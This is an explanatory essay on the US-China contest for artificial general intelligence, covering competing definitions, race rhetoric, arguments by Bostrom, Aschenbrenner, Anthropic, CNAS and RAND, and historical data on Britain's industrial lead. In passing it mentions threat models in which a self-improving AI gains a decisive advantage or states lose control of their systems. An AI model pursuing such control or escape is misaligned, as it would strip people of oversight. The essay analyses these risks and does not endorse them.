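# The contest for artificial general intelligence and its effect on world power and global governance

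## What is the contest over artificial general intelligence?

The contest over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a rivalry among companies and governments, above all those of the United States and China, to build and control AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Many politicians, executives and scholars expect the country that gets there first to lead the world afterwards and set its rules. Some are thinking of Britain, which industrialised first and was the leading power for much of the nineteenth century. Others doubt that there is a single race, that a lead would last, or that winning would benefit the winner.

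Several terms recur in the debate. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. No one has shown that it exists yet, and *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, treats it as a hypothesis on which researchers disagree. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier today may be ordinary next year. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies need to train and run these models. Hegemony is a state's lasting ability to set the terms on which other states deal with one another. Global governance is the treaties, organisations, standards and habits by which states manage shared problems without a world government.

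### What would it mean to be first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, set a much higher bar in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The chapter describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds in the same sentence that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is a different achievement from matching people, and most researchers would call it superintelligence.

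Suppose a company builds a system that can do most office jobs unaided but still loses to the best human specialists in a handful of fields. Its country has arguably reached AGI under OpenAI's definition, but under the Commission's it has not, and a rival could still get there first. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 text on international security under which AGI must be usable in essentially any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The office system would not meet that definition if it were useless in a factory or on a battlefield. METR also describes a 2023 paper in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, replaced the single threshold with five levels, the lowest for systems that match unskilled people.

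AGI has also been defined in financial terms. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, described an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in returns for early investors. Under that definition, a highly capable model that could not generate those returns would not have counted as AGI. The clause is no longer in force. AgentWiki's *AGI Definition* links to an April 2026 post in which the programmer Simon Willison called it deceased.

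Predictions of when AGI will arrive vary as much as definitions of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper adds that expected timelines have since shortened quickly, that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived.

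The word "race" is no better defined than "AGI". *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays commissioned by RAND, an American research institute, and the University of Pennsylvania. The editors did not ask contributors to share a definition of AGI or of racing, and the contributors did not converge on one. The editors also cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, who count five separate races between the United States and China. An observer therefore cannot check a claim that a country was the first to reach AGI until the speaker names a threshold. Using different thresholds, Washington and Beijing could both correctly claim to have been first, in different years.

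### Who is taking part

Private companies build the frontier models. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the main sources of AI innovation, and Meta and Elon Musk's companies compete with them. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run them.

Both governments support these companies, to different degrees. Washington funds some research and buys AI for its armed forces. To keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers, it also uses export controls, which forbid certain foreign sales or require a licence for them. Beijing sets long-term goals and steers private effort towards them. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to speed the transfer of technologies such as AI from civilian firms to the army. Segal thinks there is little question that the Communist Party is in command in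 China, even when a company's interests differ from the state's.

Neither government controls the whole supply of compute. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung produce most of the fast memory that sits beside the processors, and Japanese companies supply wafers, chemicals and production tools. A country could therefore lead in models and still rely on four or five others for the hardware to run them.

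By Segal's figures for May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China about 15 percent, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. These include the middle powers, which have real resources and influence but do not build leading frontier models. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. They hope to become strong in one part of the business, such as chips, energy or data centres, and to gain as much from using AI widely as others gain from inventing it. Some are also pressing for common rules. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI in September 2026. The United States and China did not sign the call.

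### How talk of a race grew

China's government set out its national ambitions in AI early, in a plan that the State Council, the country's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's English version, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and noted that the major developed countries were already treating it as a matter of national strategy. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than one trillion renminbi. The council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and in high-end chips.

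The 2030 goal concerns research and industry, and does not refer to AGI or to a prize that only one country can take. Foreigners soon interpreted it in those terms anyway. Within weeks, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. In a 2018 *Wired* article, Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer traced what they called an AI cold war to the Chinese plan.

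U.S. official language began to describe AGI as a race in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, a reference to the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project national priority for supplies. They also wrote that whichever country secured a lead in key technologies would tip the balance of power in its favour, but they were referring to quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI, and they judged that China was already well ahead in batteries.

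The evidence that China was racing towards AGI was thin. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). But the Commission's key findings on AI are about chips, cloud computing, models and data. They describe rapid Chinese advances and "mixed success", and mention no Chinese AGI programme.

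The Commission only advises, but the Trump administration made the race official policy on 23 July 2025 with a document entitled "Winning the Race". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which Asia Times quotes, compares the effort to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and reap "economic and military benefits". The government's web page for the White House's *AI Action Plan* refers to "security benefits" instead of military benefits.

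The more important change is in what counts as winning. The Commission had wanted the United States to acquire a particular capability before China did. The White House wanted the largest ecosystem, meaning the most people and companies around the world building on American chips and models. A country could achieve one of these goals without the other.

In 2026 descriptions of the race became shorter and less clear about what the winner would gain. Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reported on 3 July that Trump had told the broadcaster CNBC, "I really think whoever's number one is going to really win the race." On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about the idea the next day, he replied that the United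 States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

Trump repeated this argument at the United Nations on 22 September. According to Al-Monitor's *Trump at UN* (2026), he said that the country was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026), a report for a Nigerian newspaper, gives the fullest wording of his main claim: "whoever wins Superintelligence wins". World domination appears in the headline but not in the words quoted from Trump. He was also not using "superintelligence" as researchers do. In the same speech he announced that the government would from then on call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which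 he said sounded better and was more accurate. Readers of American documents written after that date have to work out which meaning is intended.

### A race that private money pays for

The Manhattan Project and the space race were government programmes, whereas private money funds most American AI development, so both comparisons mislead on this point. Segal observes that for half a century public money drove the discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet that American power came to rest on. Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, since the public one omits defence and private investment pays for much besides research, but the gap of about thirty to one is wide enough that private spending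 would still be larger after considerable correction. Private spending has kept rising, and estimates of American AI investment for 2026 exceed $700 billion. OpenAI researchers quoted by Segal thought it plausible in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country.

This arrangement changes what it means for a country to be ahead, because a company would reach AGI and its government would then have to turn that achievement into national power through contracts, regulation, persuasion or seizure. The government might not know at once that AGI had been reached, because the laboratories understand their own systems better than officials do. A company and its government can also fall out, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did between late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated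 Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its model, Claude, in operations against Iran. Segal counts China's steadier relationship between state and industry among its advantages.

Companies also have their own reasons to talk of a race. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may well believe this, but such actions would also benefit Meta.

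### Three separate claims

In his reply in Ireland, Trump assumed that there is a race, asserted that its winner "wins", and offered this as a reason not to slow down. Politicians usually make these three claims together, but they need different kinds of evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

Whether there is a race depends on what governments and companies want and what they are doing about it, which their budgets, plans and conduct can at least partly show. American companies clearly compete with one another, but it is less clear that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

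The claim that winning would bring world leadership is a prediction about cause and effect. It would matter even if nobody were racing, since a country might gain a large lead without seeking one. Accounts of how much power the leader would gain vary widely. The White House expects the leader to set standards and gain economic and military benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Evidence for the benefits the White House expects is not evidence that the leader could dominate the world. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons.

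Whether states should race for AGI is a policy judgement that the size of the prize does not settle. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, mainly because she fears a long, murky period before AGI in which governments misjudge one another. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners on safety. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence could put one state above all the rest, but they still argue against racing for it. They think the hope of gaining such an advantage would set off an arms race, in which one side might attack the other or both might lose control of what they build.

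## Why might the first country with AGI come to lead the world?

Most people who predict that the winner of the AGI race will lead the world say so in a sentence. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of the race in the Cairo Review, summarises their reasoning just as briefly, as the view that whoever reaches something like AGI will use it for strategic gain and so win. Much would have to happen between reaching AGI and leading the world, and the full argument makes five claims.

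| Claim | What could still be true if the claim is false |
|---|---|
| AGI greatly raises a country's economic and military capacity. | The first country gains prestige and some useful software, and the balance of power barely moves. |
| The first country to have AGI keeps a lead over the rest. | AGI makes every country that adopts it richer and better armed, and the first has a few good years. |
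| The lead gives that country power over other states. | The country is far richer than its rivals but cannot make them do what it wants. |
| The country can turn this power into authority over international rules. | The country often gets its way through threats and bargains, but other states do not accept its rules. |
| The rules would differ according to who wrote them. | One country leads the world, and it matters little to everyone else which one. |

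Someone who thinks each of the five claims is 80 percent likely, given the ones above it, should put the probability that all five are true at only about 33 percent. The 80 percent is just an example, since nobody has real figures. Still, a person can find every claim plausible and reasonably doubt the conclusion. A country could lead the world even if the last claim were false, but nearly all of the argument's supporters want others to care who wins, and for that they need the last claim too.

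Supporters also differ over how capable the winning country's AI would be. Bostrom and other early writers were writing about superintelligence, while many who repeat their conclusion speak of AGI. A system that does office work as well as a skilled person might add a great deal to national output, but it would not give its owner a superhuman ability to design weapons.

Two researchers at RAND write that an all-out race is driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage (Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*). To lead the world, the first country would need an advantage that is both large and lasting. An overwhelming lead that lasted six months might end before the country had built anything with it, and many rich countries have had small, enduring leads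 without ruling other countries.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) presents the most extreme version of the prediction, in which the leader could dominate the whole world. Bostrom was thinking mainly of a single company or government project whose AI begins to improve itself. Rivals would have time to copy the improvement if it took decades, but if it took days or weeks, the first project could be far ahead before any other was well under way. It might then form what Bostrom called a singleton, a single decision-making body with authority over the whole world.

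Readers soon looked for historical precedents. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on the book, commenter Joshua Fox suggested the Manhattan Project, since the United States might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons while it built more. Another commenter replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that American bombers would have had to get past a good air force. Fox also pointed to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others answered that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies.

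The United States did not try to conquer the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that people hold back from using such an advantage for reasons that may not apply to a machine, such as an unwillingness to risk everything they have for a 50% chance of doubling it. This weakens the argument that the first country with AGI would come to lead the world, because people would still make that country's decisions and might not use a decisive advantage.

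Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the reading group that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He observed that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces after a thousandfold rise in productivity, and would have only a modest fraction of world output even after a ten-thousandfold rise. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a project's assets than the project was to seize theirs.

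Those figures are much less reassuring when the leader is a superpower. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it could match all other countries combined if it tripled its output while theirs stayed the same. Its data centres would also be hard for anyone to confiscate.

Other countries would probably respond, though. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a post answering sceptics, summarises their case fairly: many projects advance together, innovations spread through trade and theft, and coalitions form to balance the front-runner. States have more practice at all this than companies do. Whether one country could still pull ahead depends on whether AI improves faster than others can copy it, which Bostrom's concept does not settle.

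### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a programme for the United States. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the geopolitics chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence would lead to military dominance. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robots would also automate physical work, and the economy might then grow by tens of percent a year, which would give the leader far more weapons as well as better ones.

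Aschenbrenner's main evidence was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were fast. He even expected the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, whereas James Fearon held that nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion.

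The 1991 Gulf War shows that better technology can beat larger numbers. But the coalition won with weapons that factories had already built and soldiers had trained to use, whereas a country two years ahead in AI models would still have to make its weapons. Aschenbrenner argued that AI would speed up manufacturing too, although he conceded that many frictions could slow things down. Victory also did not give the United States control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power until a second invasion removed him twelve years later.

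Aschenbrenner thought a treaty between the United States and China before superintelligence was "fanciful", because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. He wanted America and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years and offer a deal once China knew it could not win. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous systems in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. His model was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he said ultimately rested on American military power.

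Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since made a similar military comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines AI as a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He assumes that the geniuses exist and that their plans quickly become equipment, so the comparison illustrates how large he expects the gap to be but isn't evidence for that size.

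### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic's policy staff made a longer and more cautious case in *2028*, which describes two futures that depend on what American policymakers do now. In the better one, they tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is widening. Chinese laboratories do not match the best 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world relies on American AI, and the lead attracts allies, whose business and support extend it.

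In the worse future, Washington does little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States uses its own. Chinese companies sell cheap data centres and good-enough models abroad, mostly in poorer countries, and Beijing gains influence over the customers.

Anthropic sees competition on four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries build the most capable models.
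- **Domestic adoption:** which countries use AI best in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes the economy.

Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front but says that it is insufficient alone. In the worse future it describes, American models remain slightly better throughout, but the United States still loses ground. Anthropic is therefore arguing that a country with a large lead will have the advantage if it also uses and exports its AI widely, which differs from claiming that whoever gets to AGI first will lead the world. It also objects that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

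Anthropic argues that a lead would last mainly because of compute, in which it considers the United States far ahead. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and its models increasingly help to build their successors. The mechanism is reasonable, but the paper includes no calculation to show that a 12-month lead would be enough to shape the world's rules or that a six-month lead would be too short. Separately, Anthropic expects a comfortable lead to leave more time for safety work.

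Its reason for caring who wins is more persuasive. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI that did the watching and punishing would remove this limit. But the danger does not depend on which country invents the system, because a dictator who bought or copied it a year later could use it in the same way.

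Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells frontier models and is asking Washington to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips, stop them from learning from its models, and promote American AI abroad. Amodei also wants the law to require outside testing of frontier models, including Anthropic's, so not everything the company asks for would help it. But readers have good reason to look for support from people who do not stand to gain.

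### Would power bring authority over the rules?

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic explains at any length why other states would accept the leader's rules, a question scholars of international relations have studied for decades. Robert Gilpin's classic account, *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argues that order among states depends on the distribution of power, on prestige and on a set of rules. Gilpin used "prestige" to mean a reputation for power, which lets a state get its way without fighting. The dominant state sets rules that suit its interests, usually in the settlement after a great war.

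Power then grows at different rates in different countries, partly because of new technology, while the rules stay the same. Eventually a rising state decides that it would gain more than it would lose by trying to change them. AGI could create this mismatch between power and rules unusually quickly. If China were first, it would have new power under rules that others wrote, while the United States, if it were first, could entrench an order it already leads. Gilpin's theory gives only qualified support to the optimistic version of the argument, though, because he thought that major wars had usually settled such mismatches.

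A standard objection is that Gilpin understates the importance of consent. In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry argued that international orders last longest when leading states accept limits on their own power and give weaker states a voice, as the United States did after 1945. On this view, a country that used its AGI advantage freely might gain less authority over international rules than one that accepted limits.

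Hegemonic stability theory makes the narrower claim that an open world economy needs one dominant state to look after it. Charles Kindleberger laid the groundwork in *The World in Depression* (1973), arguing that the slump of the 1930s became so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. Stabilising it meant keeping markets open to other countries' goods, lending when private lenders stopped, and supplying cash in a panic. All countries benefit from these services, so each would rather another paid for them, and only a very large economy gains enough to pay even if others don't.

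Robert Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can outlast the dominance of the state that built them, because governments find them useful and keeping an institution is easier than creating one. In a world with AGI, working rules might therefore not require a single leader, and a new leader might find the old rules hard to replace. The first country with AGI might also decline to lead, as the United States did between the wars in Kindleberger's account, despite having the world's largest economy.

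In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Bill Drexel (2026) of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes three routes by which an AI lead might also spread a country's values. A dominant country's values might spread unaided, as Britain's arguably did; developers might build values into systems that others adopt; or the powers might negotiate controls. Drexel thinks officials rely too heavily on dominance, which is unlikely while Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months.

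The internet is Drexel's best example of a technology whose inventors didn't determine its values. American engineers designed it to be open and hard to control, but China's government turned it into a tool for censorship and surveillance. AI systems might keep their developers' values more reliably, since developers can train those values in directly, and Chinese regulations already require such systems to "uphold core socialist values". But a buyer who can retrain a model can change the values its developer trained in.

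Drexel and Aschenbrenner draw opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that American strength produced the non-proliferation regime. Drexel stresses that the American monopoly lasted only four years and gives more credit to diplomacy, including Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which prepared the way for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The dates support Drexel on how much being first mattered, since states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, long after the monopoly had ended. The United States had great influence over the nuclear rules, but it had to share the work of writing them, and the Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty.

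### How a country could gain or lose power from AGI

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines in more detail how a state could turn AGI into power. The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers what follows for the United States and China. It concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state with AGI would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to find them.

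CNAS proposes five ways AGI could change the balance of power. Supporters of the race usually have two of them in mind, economic growth and new military capabilities. A country might also gain influence over the world's information if people abroad came to rely on its AI systems for news and answers. The other two could easily hurt the country that developed AGI first. It might lose control of its systems, or AGI might upset its politics, for instance by putting many people out of work. To address the political danger, CNAS recommends programmes that would cushion AGI's effects on society.

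A country could therefore gain one kind of power while losing another. If AGI doubled a country's output in ten years but left its government too divided to keep its alliances together, the country would have a larger economy but might have less influence abroad.

The framework also divides the contest into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. Only the third phase fits the usual picture of a winner, but CNAS expects governments to face hard choices before and after it too. Its recommendations include an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which make sense only if the country in second place can still catch up.

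Officials may not know which phase they are in. CNAS warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot observe it. A government might then believe its rival was about to reach AGI when the rival was years away or already had it. CNAS calls its method "informed speculation", and the framework is most useful as a list of things to look for. It includes no estimate of how large any of the five effects would be.

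### Lead in what, by how much and for how long?

In the September 2026 essay that urged the industry to slow down, Amodei wrote that a lead in AI could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, replied the next day in *The Race to What?* (2026) that this argument was "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he objects that nobody says what the lead would be in, how big it would have to be or how long it would have to last.

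Different countries could lead in different aspects of AI. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. The lead in models might also be brief, with an American company releasing the best model in September and a Chinese company releasing a better one in October. To use drones in a war, the country with the better model would still have to obtain the minerals, build the factory, train the unit and move the equipment to where the fighting is.

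Bauschard says he would be persuaded if Chinese AI could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. That specific gap in capability would give China a serious strategic advantage, wherever its models ranked overall. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position, which assumes that governments will still be in charge of AI even if it becomes powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances unimportant.

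Supporters have given some figures for the decisive lead. Situational Awareness put it at a few months to three years, and Anthropic hopes for a lead of one to two years in model capability. But Aschenbrenner based his numbers on an analogy with a war, and Anthropic did not derive a threshold, so Bauschard's criticism still largely applies to both.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses an economic model of two blocs, a leader and a follower, to work out when a temporary lead fades and when it reinforces itself. The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. These gaps affect one another because better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

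A simplified version, without the hardware limit, shows how this works. Let *T* be the gap in technology and *D* the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each bloc uses AI:

- change in *T* = −*a* × *T* + *β* × *D*
- change in *D* = *ρ* × *T* − *b* × *D*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which copying and imitation close the two gaps, and *β* and *ρ* are the rates at which each gap widens the other. An initial lead fades if *β* × *ρ* is smaller than *a* × *b*, and grows if it is larger. As an invented example, suppose imitation alone would close both gaps at 20 percent a year. If each gap widens the other at 10 percent a year, two equal gaps shrink at about 10 percent a year. If each widens the other at 30 percent, both grow at about 10 percent a year, even though the follower copies just as fast.

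This partly answers Bauschard's question about how long a lead would last. It depends on the strength of these feedbacks, which governments can try to measure. Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran simulations across thousands of combinations of assumptions. They showed that, over wide ranges, a modest lead could either fade or grow into extreme economic dominance. Wide use and reinvestment could be enough to produce that dominance, even without an intelligence explosion. A follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small than by acting later.

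The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that companies can deploy it reliably, and it leaves out misuse and loss of control. Its output is a gap in income, and it does not include armies, nuclear weapons, alliances or treaties. Sytsma also separates the capacity for dominance from the political intent to use it. The model therefore gives a reason to think that a lead could last and make a country far richer than its rivals, but it does not show that the country could make those rivals obey.

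## What did Britain gain from industrialising first?

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, compared AI with the Industrial Revolution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). Historians use the term "Great Divergence" for the process by which the industrialising countries of Europe and North America became far richer than the rest of the world. The Council asks whether AI will cause a second one. In April the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, repeated the comparison and referred to "establishing global supremacy".

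Axios' *Unlocking AI could upend geopolitics* (2018) drew the same parallel years earlier. It credited industrialisation with cementing British superiority, but added that the United States, Germany and Japan had become great industrial powers too. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), instead compares today's rivalry with the nuclear arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s.

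The Council's paper compares AI investment, performance and use by country, and does not examine Britain's output, trade or power. The Council ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. Private investment in AI in China was $9 billion in 2024, about a twelfth of the American figure, although the Council cites an estimate of $56 billion for Chinese public spending in 2025. The United States had built 154 of the world's 331 large AI systems.

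Other figures in the paper fit the idea of a runaway leader less well. Seven countries had models among the world's top 200, and Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by only 11 months. Americans accounted for just 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic. Middle-income countries made up half of the world's generative AI use in 2024, while low-income countries made up less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity. If these patterns lasted, AI might widen the gap between rich and poor countries without putting one country far above the others. The original divergence was also between groups of countries, and Britain was only the first to industrialise.

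The Council does not answer its own question. It lists forecasts that AI will raise output by anything from about 1 to 45 percent, mostly over ten years, and it treats AGI as "generally outside the scope" of its analysis. Assessing what Britain gained from being first therefore requires looking at the history.

### How big was the lead?

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, counting handicrafts as well as factories. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reproduces his figures. The GDP shares below come from Angus Maddison's estimates of total output in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*. All the numbers are percentages of the world total.

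| Country | Manufacturing, 1750 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | GDP, 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| United States | 0.1 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 32.9 | 17.2 | 8.9 |
| India (with today's Pakistan) | 24.5 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 7.6 |

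Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880. But Britain did not catch up with China until around 1860, about ninety years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine, and the United States had overtaken Britain by 1900. Britain was therefore the world's largest manufacturer for at most forty years.

Britain never had the world's largest economy. In 1870 its GDP ranked third, behind China and India and barely ahead of the United States. Countries with huge populations produced a great deal in farming and services, which GDP includes along with manufacturing. Britain had 23 percent of world manufacturing output but only 9 percent of world GDP at almost the same date. It led the world with a much smaller share of world GDP than the United States has now, which is about a quarter.

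Britain's lead was larger per person. On Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, Britain scored 87 in 1880, about twice the score of Belgium (43) or the United States (38). By 1913 the United States had overtaken Britain, by 126 to 115. The same index shows that China and India lost industry in absolute terms, rather than just growing more slowly than Europe. China's score fell from 8 in 1750 to 3 in 1913, and India's from 7 to 2.

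Other estimates give Britain a higher peak and a steeper fall. According to *World Capitalism*, a set of American university lecture notes, Britain's share of industrial production was 32 percent in 1870 and 14 percent just before the First World War. The League of Nations published nearly identical figures in 1945. Much of the difference probably arises because Bairoch counted handicrafts, which were still a large part of Asian manufacturing in 1870.

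Comparisons of income also depend on a choice of prices. Maddison took each country's income in 1990, adjusted it for differences in the cost of living, and worked backwards using estimates of growth. A different starting year changes every earlier figure. When the economic historians Bolt and van Zanden used 2011 prices, from a year when oil was expensive, Iraq appeared to be the richest country in the world in 1820. They went back to 1990 prices but corrected the comparison between Britain and the United States with direct evidence from 1907 to 1909, when American income per head was 26 percent higher than Britain's. With this correction, American income per head caught up with Britain's in 1880, about a generation earlier than historians had thought.

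Figures for the early years are rougher still. Broadberry warns in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's estimates for the period before 1870 contain much "guesstimation". Shares for 1750 or 1820 can show that Asia's economies were far larger than Britain's, but they aren't reliable to the decimal place.

Historians are more confident about how slowly Britain grew. According to Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022), British income per head rose by only 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870, slightly more than doubling over the period. Britain moved ahead mainly because its slumps were few and mild. Aschenbrenner imagined growth of tens of percent a year after superintelligence. At 30 percent, the same increase would take about three years, so other countries would have far less time to copy the leader than Britain's rivals had.

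### From factories to power

Britain was a great power before it had much industry. In 1805, when it did only about 4 percent of the world's manufacturing, it defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar, and the East India Company already ruled large parts of India. Industrialisation can't explain that strength, and Britain might have done some of what it did later even without industrialising. But steam and iron let it use force in places that sailing navies could not reach.

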